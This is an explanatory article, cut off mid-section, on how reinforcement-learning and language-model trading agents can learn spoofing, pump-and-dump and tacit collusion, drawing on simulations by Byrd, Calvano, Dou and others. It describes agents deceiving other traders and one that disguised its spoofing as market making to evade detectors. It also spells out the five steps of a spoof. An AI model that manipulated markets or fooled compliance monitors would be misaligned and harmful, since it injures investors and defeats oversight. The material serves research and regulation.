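# How AI trading agents can learn to manipulate markets, and who is liable

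## What manipulation is, and how a trading program learns

Market manipulation is trading, or spreading information, in a way that misleads other people about an asset's price or about how many people want to buy and sell it. Until recently, a person had to think of the scheme. Now a program that is told only to make money, and learns from its own profits, may discover that it earns the most by deceiving other traders or by declining to compete with them.

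A trading agent, here and in what follows, is software that chooses and sends its own buy and sell orders.

### The order book

Most share and futures exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), sorted by price. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Shares wanted | Bid | Ask | Shares offered |
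|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.99 | 100.01 | 200 |
| 500 | 99.98 | 100.02 | 600 |
| 400 | 99.97 | 100.03 | 400 |

The best bid is 99.99 and the best ask is 100.01. The gap between them is called the spread. Someone who wants 300 shares at once buys the 200 on offer at 100.01 and another 100 at 100.02, which raises the best ask to 100.02. A more patient buyer adds a bid to the left-hand side and waits.

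The patient buyer can also cancel her order, which removes it from the book without a trade, usually at little or no cost. Cancelling is not suspicious in itself. Market makers, the firms that quote a buying and a selling price all day and profit from the spread, withdraw and replace their quotes whenever their estimate of the price changes. But everyone can see an order while it waits. A new bid for 5,000 shares at 99.98 would bring the book above to 6,200 shares of demand against 1,200 of supply. The shares would look sought after, even though nobody had traded and nothing about the company had changed.

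That appearance matters because other traders' software acts on it. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed a group of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) describes models that forecast the price mainly from the state of the order book, using hundreds or even thousands of inputs. Common inputs include the volume waiting in the book and the imbalance between its two sides. A deliberate disturbance of the book therefore feeds directly into the forecasts and then into other firms' orders.

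### Spoofing and collusion

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others see false supply or demand. For example, a trader with 200 shares to sell could get 99.99 each by selling immediately. Instead, she offers them at 100.02 and then places a 5,000-share bid. Other traders, or their programs, take the large volume of bids as a sign that the price is about to rise, so they buy the shares on offer at 100.01 and 100.02. Once her shares have sold, she cancels the bid. She has made an extra three cents a share, which is very little unless a program can repeat the process all day.

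A trader can also manipulate a market using only real orders, by buying heavily to push the price up and then selling to people who buy because it is rising.

In collusion, rivals hold back from competing with each other so that all of them earn more. Two market makers who would each have quoted 99.99 and 100.01 to win business may instead both quote 99.97 and 100.03, tripling the spread their customers pay. Unlike spoofing, collusion may involve no false signal to other traders. In this example, both firms would honour their quotes, and neither has misled anyone about supply or demand.

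To identify collusion, market regulators have looked for explicit communication or intent, according to Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra. The dominant view is that human traders could hardly sustain collusion without it. That view leaves out algorithmic collusion, in which learning programs earn more than competition would allow without any agreement or message between them. The definitions of manipulation and collusion are both hard to apply to a program, because manipulation depends on what somebody meant to do and collusion has traditionally depended on an agreement. The section on liability covers the legal tests.

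### From fixed rules to learned ones

Older trading algorithms are hard-coded. A programmer writes each rule as a condition and an action, such as buying if the price has risen by more than 1 per cent in ten seconds. Anyone with access to the code can read these rules, and if the program spoofs, it does so because somebody wrote spoofing into them.

The AFM's study distinguishes two points at which learning can enter. At many firms, a statistical model has replaced the condition. It weighs a thousand features of the order book to predict whether the price will be higher one second from now, while the action that follows, sending a buy order, stays fixed in the code. The firms told the AFM that they saw no added risk of such a program learning to manipulate. This seems right, because the model only forecasts and people decided what to do with the forecast, although somebody else's spoofing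 can still mislead the model.

The other possibility is to let the model choose the action. The programmer supplies a list of possible actions (bid at the best price, bid five levels down, cancel, wait) and a measure of success, but does not know in advance which action the program will pick in a given market. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that have earned reward.

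A state is whatever the program can observe at one moment, such as the best bid and ask, the volume on each side and the number of shares it holds. In each state the program takes an action. The market then moves to a new state, and the program receives a reward, a single number that in trading is normally the profit or loss since the last step. At first the program has no experience, so it tries actions more or less at random, which is called exploration. Choosing the action with the best record so far is called exploitation. A program that explores too little settles on the first action that worked, while one that explores too much rarely uses what it has learned. Designers generally start with a lot of exploration and gradually reduce it.

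### The Q-learning rule

Q-learning, the method Goldstein and his colleagues use in their simulations, is a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. In its simplest form the estimates sit in a table, with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step the program corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

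- s is the state the program was in, and a is the action it took there.
- Q(s,a) is the estimate of the total profit, now and later, that follows from taking a in s. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry.
- r is the reward that came straight after the action.
- s′ is the state the market moved to, and a′ stands for any action available there, so max Q(s′,a′) is the estimate for the best of them.
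- γ (gamma), from 0 up to 1, is the discount on the future. At 0 only the next reward counts; near 1, later profits count almost in full.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, the weight of the new experience against the old estimate.

The last term lets an action gain value from the state it leads to, even if the action itself earns nothing. In a made-up example, a program has shares waiting for sale, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. While exploring, it places a large bid below the best price. The bid earns nothing immediately, so r is 0. But the book is now heavy with bids, and the table already gives the best action in that state a value of 10, because buyers tend to turn up when the book looks like that. The entry for "place the large bid" started at 0 and becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.95 × 10), or 0.95. If the same thing keeps happening, the entry climbs towards 9.5. If the best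 honest alternative is worth 7, then once the entry passes 7 the program will place the large bid whenever it exploits what it has learned.

The reward formula has no term for the law. It includes profit because a designer put it there, and it accounts for a fine, a compliance rule or another trader's loss only if somebody adds it. The program can learn from just the record of what happened after the large bid, without any model of what the bid leads other traders to believe.

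For this reason, and partly because of talks with academics, the AFM thought a reinforcement-learning trader would probably learn to manipulate if it met other programs it could fool and profited from fooling them. The simulations in the next section test this judgement about incentives.

### What is in use in late 2026

Trading firms routinely use learned components inside systems that people designed. In the AFM's sample, 80 to 100 per cent of the firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures contained one. None of the firms used reinforcement learning for trading, though most thought it promising. The sample was a small group of Dutch firms, and their answers are now four years old.

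The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members are banks, trading firms and their clients, reports in *AI in Trading* (2026) that AI is still most commonly used as a module within a larger system. The module forecasts prices or volumes, or estimates how easily an asset will trade, and passes the result to conventional code. Before any order reaches the market, it must clear controls that contain no AI, such as limits on price, order size and total position. These controls protect well against a malfunctioning model but are much weaker against spoofing, since a deceptive order can have an acceptable size and price. FMSB itself wants separate controls that look for prohibited patterns of behaviour.

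Reinforcement learning seems to have moved closer to use in live trading since 2022. One of FMSB's illustrative cases is a currency dealer that uses it to time trades and adjust the prices it offers clients. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) mentions order execution as a task that firms may give to self-learning algorithms. In both descriptions, the program operates within tight limits.

FMSB's review, published in February, found no fully self-directed trading agents in wholesale markets. Such agents would choose their own strategy and trade it without human supervision. The Dutch regulator was a little more cautious in April, calling fully autonomous trading by AI agents "not widespread". In June, Sarah Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and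 that this could change quickly. But she cites FMSB's review for the first point, so her speech is not independent evidence of it, and the review relies on what the industry says about itself.

Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a figure from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out chains of actions by itself. The figure covers every use in a firm, including sorting documents, so it does not show how many firms use agentic AI to trade.

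Professional traders do not expect to hand over to AI agents soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published on 20 November. Traders have a stake in the question, and some of the people who employ them sound less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, an undated article in the trade publication Risk.net, senior figures at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm see hedging and bond trading as suitable for automation. One executive raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, which would still leave a human supervisor.

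Retail investors have got further. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a dedicated account, where the agent can place orders without the customer approving each one. The agent can reach only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents and that the customer bears the risk. The service began with shares and soon added options, and by July the company had said that cryptocurrency would follow. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public, SoFi and Coinbase, all launched between the end of March and the end of June. On 23 June seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about such services, including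 when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

Unlike the Q-learner above, a typical retail agent is a language model, already trained by its developer, that follows a customer's written instructions. It does not normally update itself after each profit or loss, so rewards lead less directly to spoofing. A small account also has little effect on the order book of a large company. It is unclear how well the agents trade. The Information said in the summer that the feature was probably too new for the firms involved to judge.

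### Whether it has happened

Neither the AFM's 2023 study nor FMSB's review documents a live case of manipulation that a learning agent discovered for itself. The AFM lists learned manipulation and tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement) as risks it did not encounter, but the models in its sample could only forecast prices, so it was unlikely to find either. FMSB describes two hypothetical bond dealers whose reinforcement-learning agents might learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them, but it calls unintended spoofing only "conceptually possible". Goldstein relies on simulation partly because no available data show which traders use which algorithms.

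The lack of a case is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because outsiders have limited data. An exchange's public data feed typically shows the price and size of orders as they arrive and disappear, but not who sent them. A 5,000-share bid that appears and vanishes within a second may come from a spoofer, from a market maker who has revised an estimate, or from a program that has learned that such bids are profitable. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to connect the bid to a sale on the other side of the book, use non-public records to trace both to one firm, and then find out how that firm's software came to act as it did.

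Regulators can see more, because European trading firms must identify in their transaction reports the algorithm that executed each trade, and supervisors can request the order records that exchanges keep. But regulators cannot tell from this label whether a programmer wrote the behaviour or the program learned it, and the AFM asks how much retraining an algorithm can undergo before it counts as a new one. The AFM also warns that learned manipulation could stretch over several markets or instruments, in which case one exchange's records might show only part of it. Collusion would be even harder to spot, because the quotes would be genuine and there would be no suspicious cancellation to investigate. The spread would be rather wide, but nobody has a record of what it would have been if the programs had competed.

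## How a single profit-seeking agent learns to spoof

A spoofer who wants to sell at a higher price goes through five steps:

1. Buy shares at the going price, or start with shares already in hand.
2. Place large bids just below the best bid, so that sellers will normally trade with the best bid first.
3. Wait while traders who read the order book push the price up.
4. Sell the shares at the higher price.
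5. Cancel the bids.

The scheme depends on the third step. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measured how trading in six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023 varied with the balance of the order book. Traders sent market orders to buy Apple shares about once every two seconds when bids made up more than two-thirds of the volume at the best prices, and about once every 17 seconds when asks did. An offer to sell Apple at the best ask had a 58 per cent chance of finding a buyer within five seconds in a bid-heavy book, against 44 per cent in an ask-heavy one. For Cisco the chances were 18 and 7 per cent. These are correlations from ordinary trading, where heavy bidding may reflect real good news, so a false bid might move other traders less than the figures suggest.

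The spoofer also risks buying a lot of shares she doesn't want. If the price drops suddenly, somebody may fill her false bids before she can cancel them.

### How the profit reaches the false bids

In an invented example, a Q-learning agent holds 1,000 shares bought at $100.00. Selling them immediately would earn nothing. If it places large bids first, the price rises by 10 cents and the sale earns $100. The agent's value estimates all start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount γ is 0.9, and each round ends with the sale.

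On the first pass the agent is still exploring and happens to place the bids and then sell. The bids earn nothing and lead to a state that has no value yet, so their entry in the table stays at 0. The entry for the sale becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. On the second pass the bids again earn nothing, but they now lead to a state in which the best action is worth 10. Their entry becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10), or 0.9. Reward for the sale has flowed back to the deceptive step, and it keeps flowing:

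| Pass | Value of placing the bids | Value of the sale that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 23.8 | 65.1 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 99.5 |

Selling immediately is still worth 0, so from the second pass on, the agent places the bids whenever it acts on what it has learned. If γ were 0, it would never learn to spoof, because the bids themselves earn no profit.

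The agent can learn to cancel in a similar way. If it leaves its bids in the book after the sale, other traders may sell to it at the inflated price, and it loses money when the price falls back. Its estimated value for waiting then turns negative, while its estimated value for cancelling stays near zero.

### Byrd's simulated market

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether this happens when nobody arranges the sequence in advance. The simulated stock market contained 500 "zero-intelligence" traders, which sent random bids and offers around a private estimate of the share's worth, and 500 value traders, which compared the market price with their own estimates. Another ten high-frequency traders predicted the next price move from the imbalance between bids and offers in the order book, so they were the only traders a false bid could mislead directly.

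Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand and used it to train a detector. The detector, a neural network, scores a trader's last 20 actions from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble the spoofer's. It made 36 false alarms and one miss in roughly 520,000 test sequences.

Byrd then tested learning agents, whose reward was the dollar gain or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and traded for another ten, and Byrd repeated the experiment ten times. A restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell what it held or do nothing. It could not leave a bid waiting or cancel one, so it could not spoof. It made a mean daily profit of $405, and its detector score was 0.000.

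The unconstrained agent had three more actions: place a bid below the current price, cancel all waiting orders, and replace an old bid with a new one. It made $61,764 a day with bids of 2,500 shares, but profit varied with bid size, from $23,644 at 750 shares to $120,997 at 1,500. Its detector score averaged 0.755 across all the bid sizes Byrd tried.

The spoofing came at the expense of the order-book readers. In the 2,500-share runs, nine of them lost an average of $756,587 a day each, and the tenth, which had the fastest connection, lost $214,718. Together they lost about $7.0 million a day. The spoofer collected less than 1 per cent of that, so its own profit would be a very poor guide to the harm it did. Nearly all the rest of the money went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, presumably because they sold to the misled traders at inflated prices.

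### Reward shaping and action reranking

Byrd then tried two ways of using the detector to steer the agent during training. In the formulas below, Θ is the detector's score.

Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale if the actions before it look like spoofing:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A $100 profit counts as $100 if the score is 0 and as $10 if the score is 0.9.

Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agents pick actions at random, but with higher odds for actions of higher value:

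P(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,j)

Here P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over every available action j. Before each choice, the reranking program adds each candidate action to the recent history, scores the result, and shrinks the action's value accordingly:

P(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) × [1 − Θ(a)]) / Σ e^(Q(s,j) × [1 − Θ(j)])

Θ(a) is the score the history would have if action a were added. Suppose placing a bid has a value of 2 and waiting has a value of 1. Without reranking, the agent places the bid 73 per cent of the time. With reranking, it places the bid 31 per cent of the time if bidding would bring the score to 0.9 and waiting would leave it at 0.

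| Agent | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Daily loss of a typical order-book reader | Combined loss of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 | about $14,000 |
| Unconstrained | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 | about $7.0 million |
| Reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 | about $790,000 |
| Action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 | about $770,000 |

Both methods cut the other traders' losses by almost 90%. They also eliminated the unconstrained agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when someone filled its false bids.

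But neither formula forbids any action. Under reward shaping, if every sale had a score of 0.99, a day's spoofing worth $61,764 would still count for $618, which is more than the restricted agent earned. Reranking makes a suspicious action more likely when the action's value is negative, because multiplying that value by a number below 1 moves it up towards zero.

### What the remaining profit shows

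Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof. But they earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book readers still lost heavily. An unconstrained agent with 750-share bids earned hardly more than the guided agents.

Some of the profit may come from honest trading. A guided agent could place a waiting bid, which gets a better price than buying immediately, and the restricted agent could not. Byrd's hand-written honest strategy, which made $517 a day, did not use waiting bids either, so there is no benchmark for what honest bidding could earn in this market. But waiting bids alone seem unlikely to cost nine of the ten order-book readers around $85,000 a day each.

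The low scores are also averages, so a mean of 0.043 could come from a program that almost never does anything suspicious, or from one that spoofs blatantly in one sequence out of 23. The agents may also have found ways to mislead the order-book readers that the detector does not recognise. The detector learned from variants of a single hand-written strategy, and its final version uses only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its direction (buy or sell). It has no information about price or size, so it cannot distinguish a bid for 100 shares from a bid for 10,000. Byrd equates spoofing with a high score for the purposes of the study, and accepts that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

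One way to distinguish patient buying from the five-step spoof would be to bar the agent from bidding while it already holds its full quota of shares. The agent could still buy patiently under that rule, but it couldn't carry out the spoof.

Better detectors would help, but they can still miss manipulation or flag legitimate trading. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review of AI risks in finance, describes a program that learned both to spoof a simulated market and to make the activity look like legitimate market making. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned detector which caught every manipulative episode in its test also flagged 15 per cent of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. The near-perfect test score of Byrd's detector probably overstates its accuracy, because the simulated population had no separate class of market makers.

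### How much of the spoof was already on the menu

Byrd's unconstrained agent chose among six actions, and Byrd set the size of its bids and their distance from the best price. The agent had to discover when to bid, sell and cancel, but it did not have to invent the false bid, so its discovery was real, though modest. Other studies differ in how much they leave the program to discover.

In an earlier model, the agent has much less to learn. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a rising market as a small grid, in which a trader moves from square to square towards a target portfolio. A shortage of willing counterparties blocks one square. The trader can go around the block or use a ready-made "manipulative buy" to move the block out of the way. From one starting square, the honest route takes four steps and the spoofing route takes two. The program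 knows the rules of the grid and calculates the best action for each square, so it doesn't need trial and error.

Spoofing was optimal in most squares of the grid until Martínez-Miranda and colleagues added fines, which raised the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53. It remained optimal in some squares even when it worked only one time in ten. The model is useful for thinking about penalties, but it cannot show that a program would come up with spoofing. The researchers also chose the grid, and they acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on others.

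In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) give a "manipulator" agent a bonus for turnover, that is, for changing its position as much as possible. The agent can buy, hold or sell at recorded cryptocurrency prices, which its own trades do not affect. It cannot spoof because there is no order book, and its frequent trading is directly rewarded, so the study provides no evidence on whether an agent would discover manipulation unprompted.

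The model by Cartea and colleagues comes closest to excluding spoofing from the actions the agent can choose. Their market maker can place a small or a large order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or do nothing. A large order expires automatically after one period. Spoofing in this model means placing a large order on one side and then an order on the other, so no single action is a spoof. The reward is the change in wealth minus a penalty that grows with the square of the shares held.

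The paper works out the best possible strategy mathematically instead of training a particular program, so the result applies to any algorithm good enough to find that strategy. Two conditions are central. Sell orders must be more likely to fill than buy orders when the book is heavy with bids, and buy orders must be more likely to fill when it is heavy with asks. If these conditions hold and large orders can tilt the book, the best strategy includes spoofing for some sizes of the penalty. This was true of every Nasdaq stock the paper considered. Spoofing becomes more frequent as the market maker grows more tolerant of risk, and less attractive as the spread narrows.

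This is better evidence than Byrd's that the incentive is general, because it doesn't depend on a single program or on a detector. However, it stretches the meaning of "spoofing", because in some cases the market maker would be pleased if somebody filled the large order, since she could quickly resell the shares at a profit. A later version of the work, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), calls all these strategies "manipulation" and keeps "spoofing" for cases in which the trader prefers the deceptive order to go unfilled. That excludes the Amazon example in the 2023 paper, where the strategy was optimal only when the market maker wanted the order filled. The distinction matters in law, where spoofing requires an intent to cancel.

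### Whether other traders would keep responding

The order-book readers in Byrd's simulation lose $7.0 million a day and never change their rule. A real firm would switch its program off or retrain it to ignore large bids that tend to vanish. The other traders in the model by Cartea and colleagues also never change how they respond to the book. Both studies show what an agent can learn when other traders do not adapt, but neither shows how long the strategy would stay profitable if they did.

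The strength of the initial response also differs between stocks. Nandi and colleagues used one day of Nasdaq data from June 2012 to compare the imbalance of the book with the price change over the next second. A shift from a balanced book to one with only bids corresponded to a price rise of about half of the half-spread (the distance from the midpoint to the best price) for Microsoft and a third of it for Intel, but at most 3 per cent of it for Apple, Amazon and Google. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) estimates that 31 per cent of large orders on cryptocurrency exchanges could spoof the market. This figure does not measure how many traders actually spoofed.

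An agent can learn from the market's response to its trades only if its training includes that response. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from the most profitable old ones, over 15 million simulation runs. The algorithm found a manipulative strategy when prices reacted to its trades, but not in backtests, which replay a fixed price history that the trades cannot change. Training only on recorded prices therefore gives a firm some protection, at least until the agent starts learning in the live market. Training in a simulator with reactive traders is more realistic but removes that protection.

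Newer work replaces the table of values with deep neural networks, which can choose any order size instead of picking from a short list. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested such an agent. Within 500 practice rounds, it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. This is a pump and dump, which manipulates prices through real trades rather than false orders. The agent made a statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm, but not at a level of volatility calibrated to Microsoft shares. The strategies that Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated with full knowledge of the market also made no significant profit at that level.

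Even in calm markets, the discovery is less impressive than it sounds. The reward formula counts the price of shares bought as income, which favours buying at every step, and the rules force the agent to end with no shares. Together, these more or less lead to steady buying followed by one big sale. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the formula, the agent's early trades became sales.

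### Language-model traders

Nandi and colleagues also ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had ordinary tasks, either to buy a set quantity cheaply or to make a market. In many of the sessions, prices followed the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book, so a false bid could have moved them. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which a new order trades against a waiting order from the same account. Sonnet traded against itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions that had neither pre-trade controls nor a reminder about conduct. When the researchers directly asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule, it refused in all 240 rounds.

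This is mildly reassuring about the retail agents now on sale, which also follow written instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that learn from profit. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, with one decision a minute, and the models did not update themselves on the results, so the reward for a sale could not reinforce an earlier bid. A firm could train a language model on trading profits, as Byrd did with a Q-learner, and these sessions do not show whether the model would still behave well.

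## How several agents learn to collude and to move prices together

Byrd's spoofing agent learned against traders whose rules never changed. When several agents learn in the same market, the best action for each depends on what the others have learned. They may settle into a pattern that earns them all more than competing would. The best-known demonstration comes from the pricing of ordinary products.

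### Pricing programs that stop competing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products, each using a Q-learning program to set its price. In every period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table had 3,375 entries (15 × 15 states × 15 prices). Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could not exchange messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

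The paper measures collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_competition) / (π_monopoly − π_competition)

- π is the average profit per firm once the programs' strategies have stopped changing.
- π_competition is what each firm would earn if both set their best price for the current period alone.
- π_monopoly is what each would earn if the two set their prices as a single firm.

Δ measures profit on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is perfect collusion. Any Δ above 0 means the firms earn supracompetitive profit, which is more than they would earn if they competed. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and Δ ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they examined most closely, Δ averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs.

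To check whether the high prices only meant that the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own strategy. The product cost 1 to make and would have sold for about 1.47 under competition. In the runs where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call the rival's response punishment, although the program has only learned which price earns the most after the other firm cuts its own.

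After a small forced price cut, both programs first dropped their prices below the cut price and only then raised them. This counts against the objection in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) that the programs may simply be returning to their usual price after a disturbance, because a simple return would not lower prices further first. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut, also earned little more than competitive profits.

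The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average before their strategies stopped changing. At one price change every five minutes, that would take about eight years, though profits began to rise much earlier.

### Two informed traders

The same logic applies to trading. In an invented example, two traders know that a share is worth 10 cents more than its current price. Each lot either trader buys raises the price by 1 cent. If they buy x₁ and x₂ lots, the first earns x₁(10 − x₁ − x₂), and the second earns x₂(10 − x₁ − x₂).

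| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The first defects | 3.75 | 2.5 | 14.06 | 9.38 |

Defecting earns the first trader an extra 1.56 once. If it ends cooperation for good, it then costs her 1.39 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, which plays the same role as γ in Q-learning, holding back pays if

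12.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 14.06 + 11.11δ/(1 − δ)

This is true when δ is at least about 0.53. At 0.95, a common value in the simulations, the lost future profits are worth about 26, so an agent would lose far more than it gained by defecting.

However, the two firms in the pricing study could see each other's prices, whereas a trader usually can't see who sent which order. The main clue is the price, which rises by 5 cents if both traders hold back and by 6.25 cents if one defects, but other people's orders move it too.

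### A market with informed agents

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to see what learning agents make of this problem. They started from Kyle's 1985 model, in which a trader with private information hides among people who trade at random. Their version has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, two in the main experiments, know what the asset is worth. Q-learning agents play this role.
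- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets a price. It tries to keep the price near the asset's worth while avoiding a large inventory.

Each period has a new asset, whose true value becomes public at the end of the period. An agent's state consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. Based on this state, the agent chooses one of 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and found that agents earned profits above the competitive level under a wide range of conditions, but for two different reasons.

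### Price triggers in quiet markets

With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the agents learn a price-trigger strategy. They hold back while the price stays in an expected range and trade aggressively once it leaves that range.

The agents learn to collude in stages. Early on, both trade more or less at random, and large orders earn the most. As exploration fades, both therefore trade aggressively against each other, and the estimated value of doing so falls. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders do better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders also keep the next price move moderate, so the agents return to the same state and the habit reinforces itself. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimated value, so the agents go back to it, which punishes deviation from small orders.

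Dou and colleagues tested the finished strategies by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's average trade did not change what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent each set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which had weakened by the second period. The agents reacted this way even though none of them had defected, because they could judge only by the price. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' state, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the price trigger was sustaining the profits.

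With the trigger in place, Δ averaged about 0.75, but the agents' profits were only about 10 per cent higher than under competition. The gain is small because even a perfect cartel earns only slightly more than competing traders do. In the two-trader example it earns 12.5 per cent more, and three-quarters of that is about 9 per cent. Each agent in the simulation made about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Collusion accounts for roughly 10 of that loss, and the investors would have lost the rest to better-informed traders anyway.

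### Over-pruning in noisy markets

The trigger stops working when noise traders dominate the price, because a large price move no longer reveals much about the other speculator's trades. It also fails at any noise level if there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to protect their information, and the price again reveals little about their trades.

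The agents still earned profits above the competitive level in these markets because of over-pruning, a learning error in which a program permanently drops aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses.

Suppose one of the two traders above is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that, for simplicity, gives no weight to future profits. Its rival buys 2.5 lots. The learner correctly estimates an expected profit of 14.06 from buying 3.75 lots and 12.5 from buying 2.5 lots, so it buys 3.75. In that period, noise traders happen to buy 10 lots. The price overshoots the true value by 6.25 cents, and the learner loses 23.4. Its estimate for the larger order falls to 0.9 × 14.06 − 0.1 × 23.4, or about 10.3. The smaller order now has the higher estimate, so the learner switches to it. The estimate for the larger order then stays at 10.3 because Q-learning updates only the estimate for the order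 it places.

If the noise traders had sold 10 lots instead, the learner would have made 51.6 and raised its estimate to 17.8. That is too high, but the learner would have kept placing the larger order, and ordinary results would have pulled the estimate back down. Bad luck can also lower the estimate for the smaller order, but by less, because the learner loses money on fewer lots. Over time, the learner tends to abandon the larger orders.

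Here, too, the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period. That agent made more money and the other made less. In the next period, both went back to their usual orders, so the arrangement did not depend on a threat of punishment.

It is debatable whether this is collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high profits sustained by rewards and punishments, and Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not qualify. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, goes further and asks how there can be any collusion without an agreement. The result is much the same for the investors on the other side of the trades, but the distinction affects how long the profits would last. An over-pruned agent misses an easy gain in every period, so its owner could make more money by fixing it, and a rival with a better program could exploit it. When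 the agents use price triggers, neither firm gains much by changing only its own program.

Δ is high when there is little noise or a lot of it, and lower in between, where the price is too noisy for triggers but not noisy enough for severe over-pruning. The paper still describes profits as supracompetitive at every noise level, whereas Goldstein later summarised the result as collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle".

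The market works less well in both cases. When the two traders in the example compete, their buying closes 6.67 cents of the 10-cent gap between price and value. When they hold back, it closes only 5 cents, so everyone else can learn less from the price about what the share is worth. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning that the market absorbed random orders less easily. They also warn that limiting an agent's memory, an obvious way to prevent price triggers, could make over-pruning worse.

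### Agents that plan ahead

The Q-learners above react to the current state. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the agents also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change the market they face later. The simulated market now includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price is rising, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

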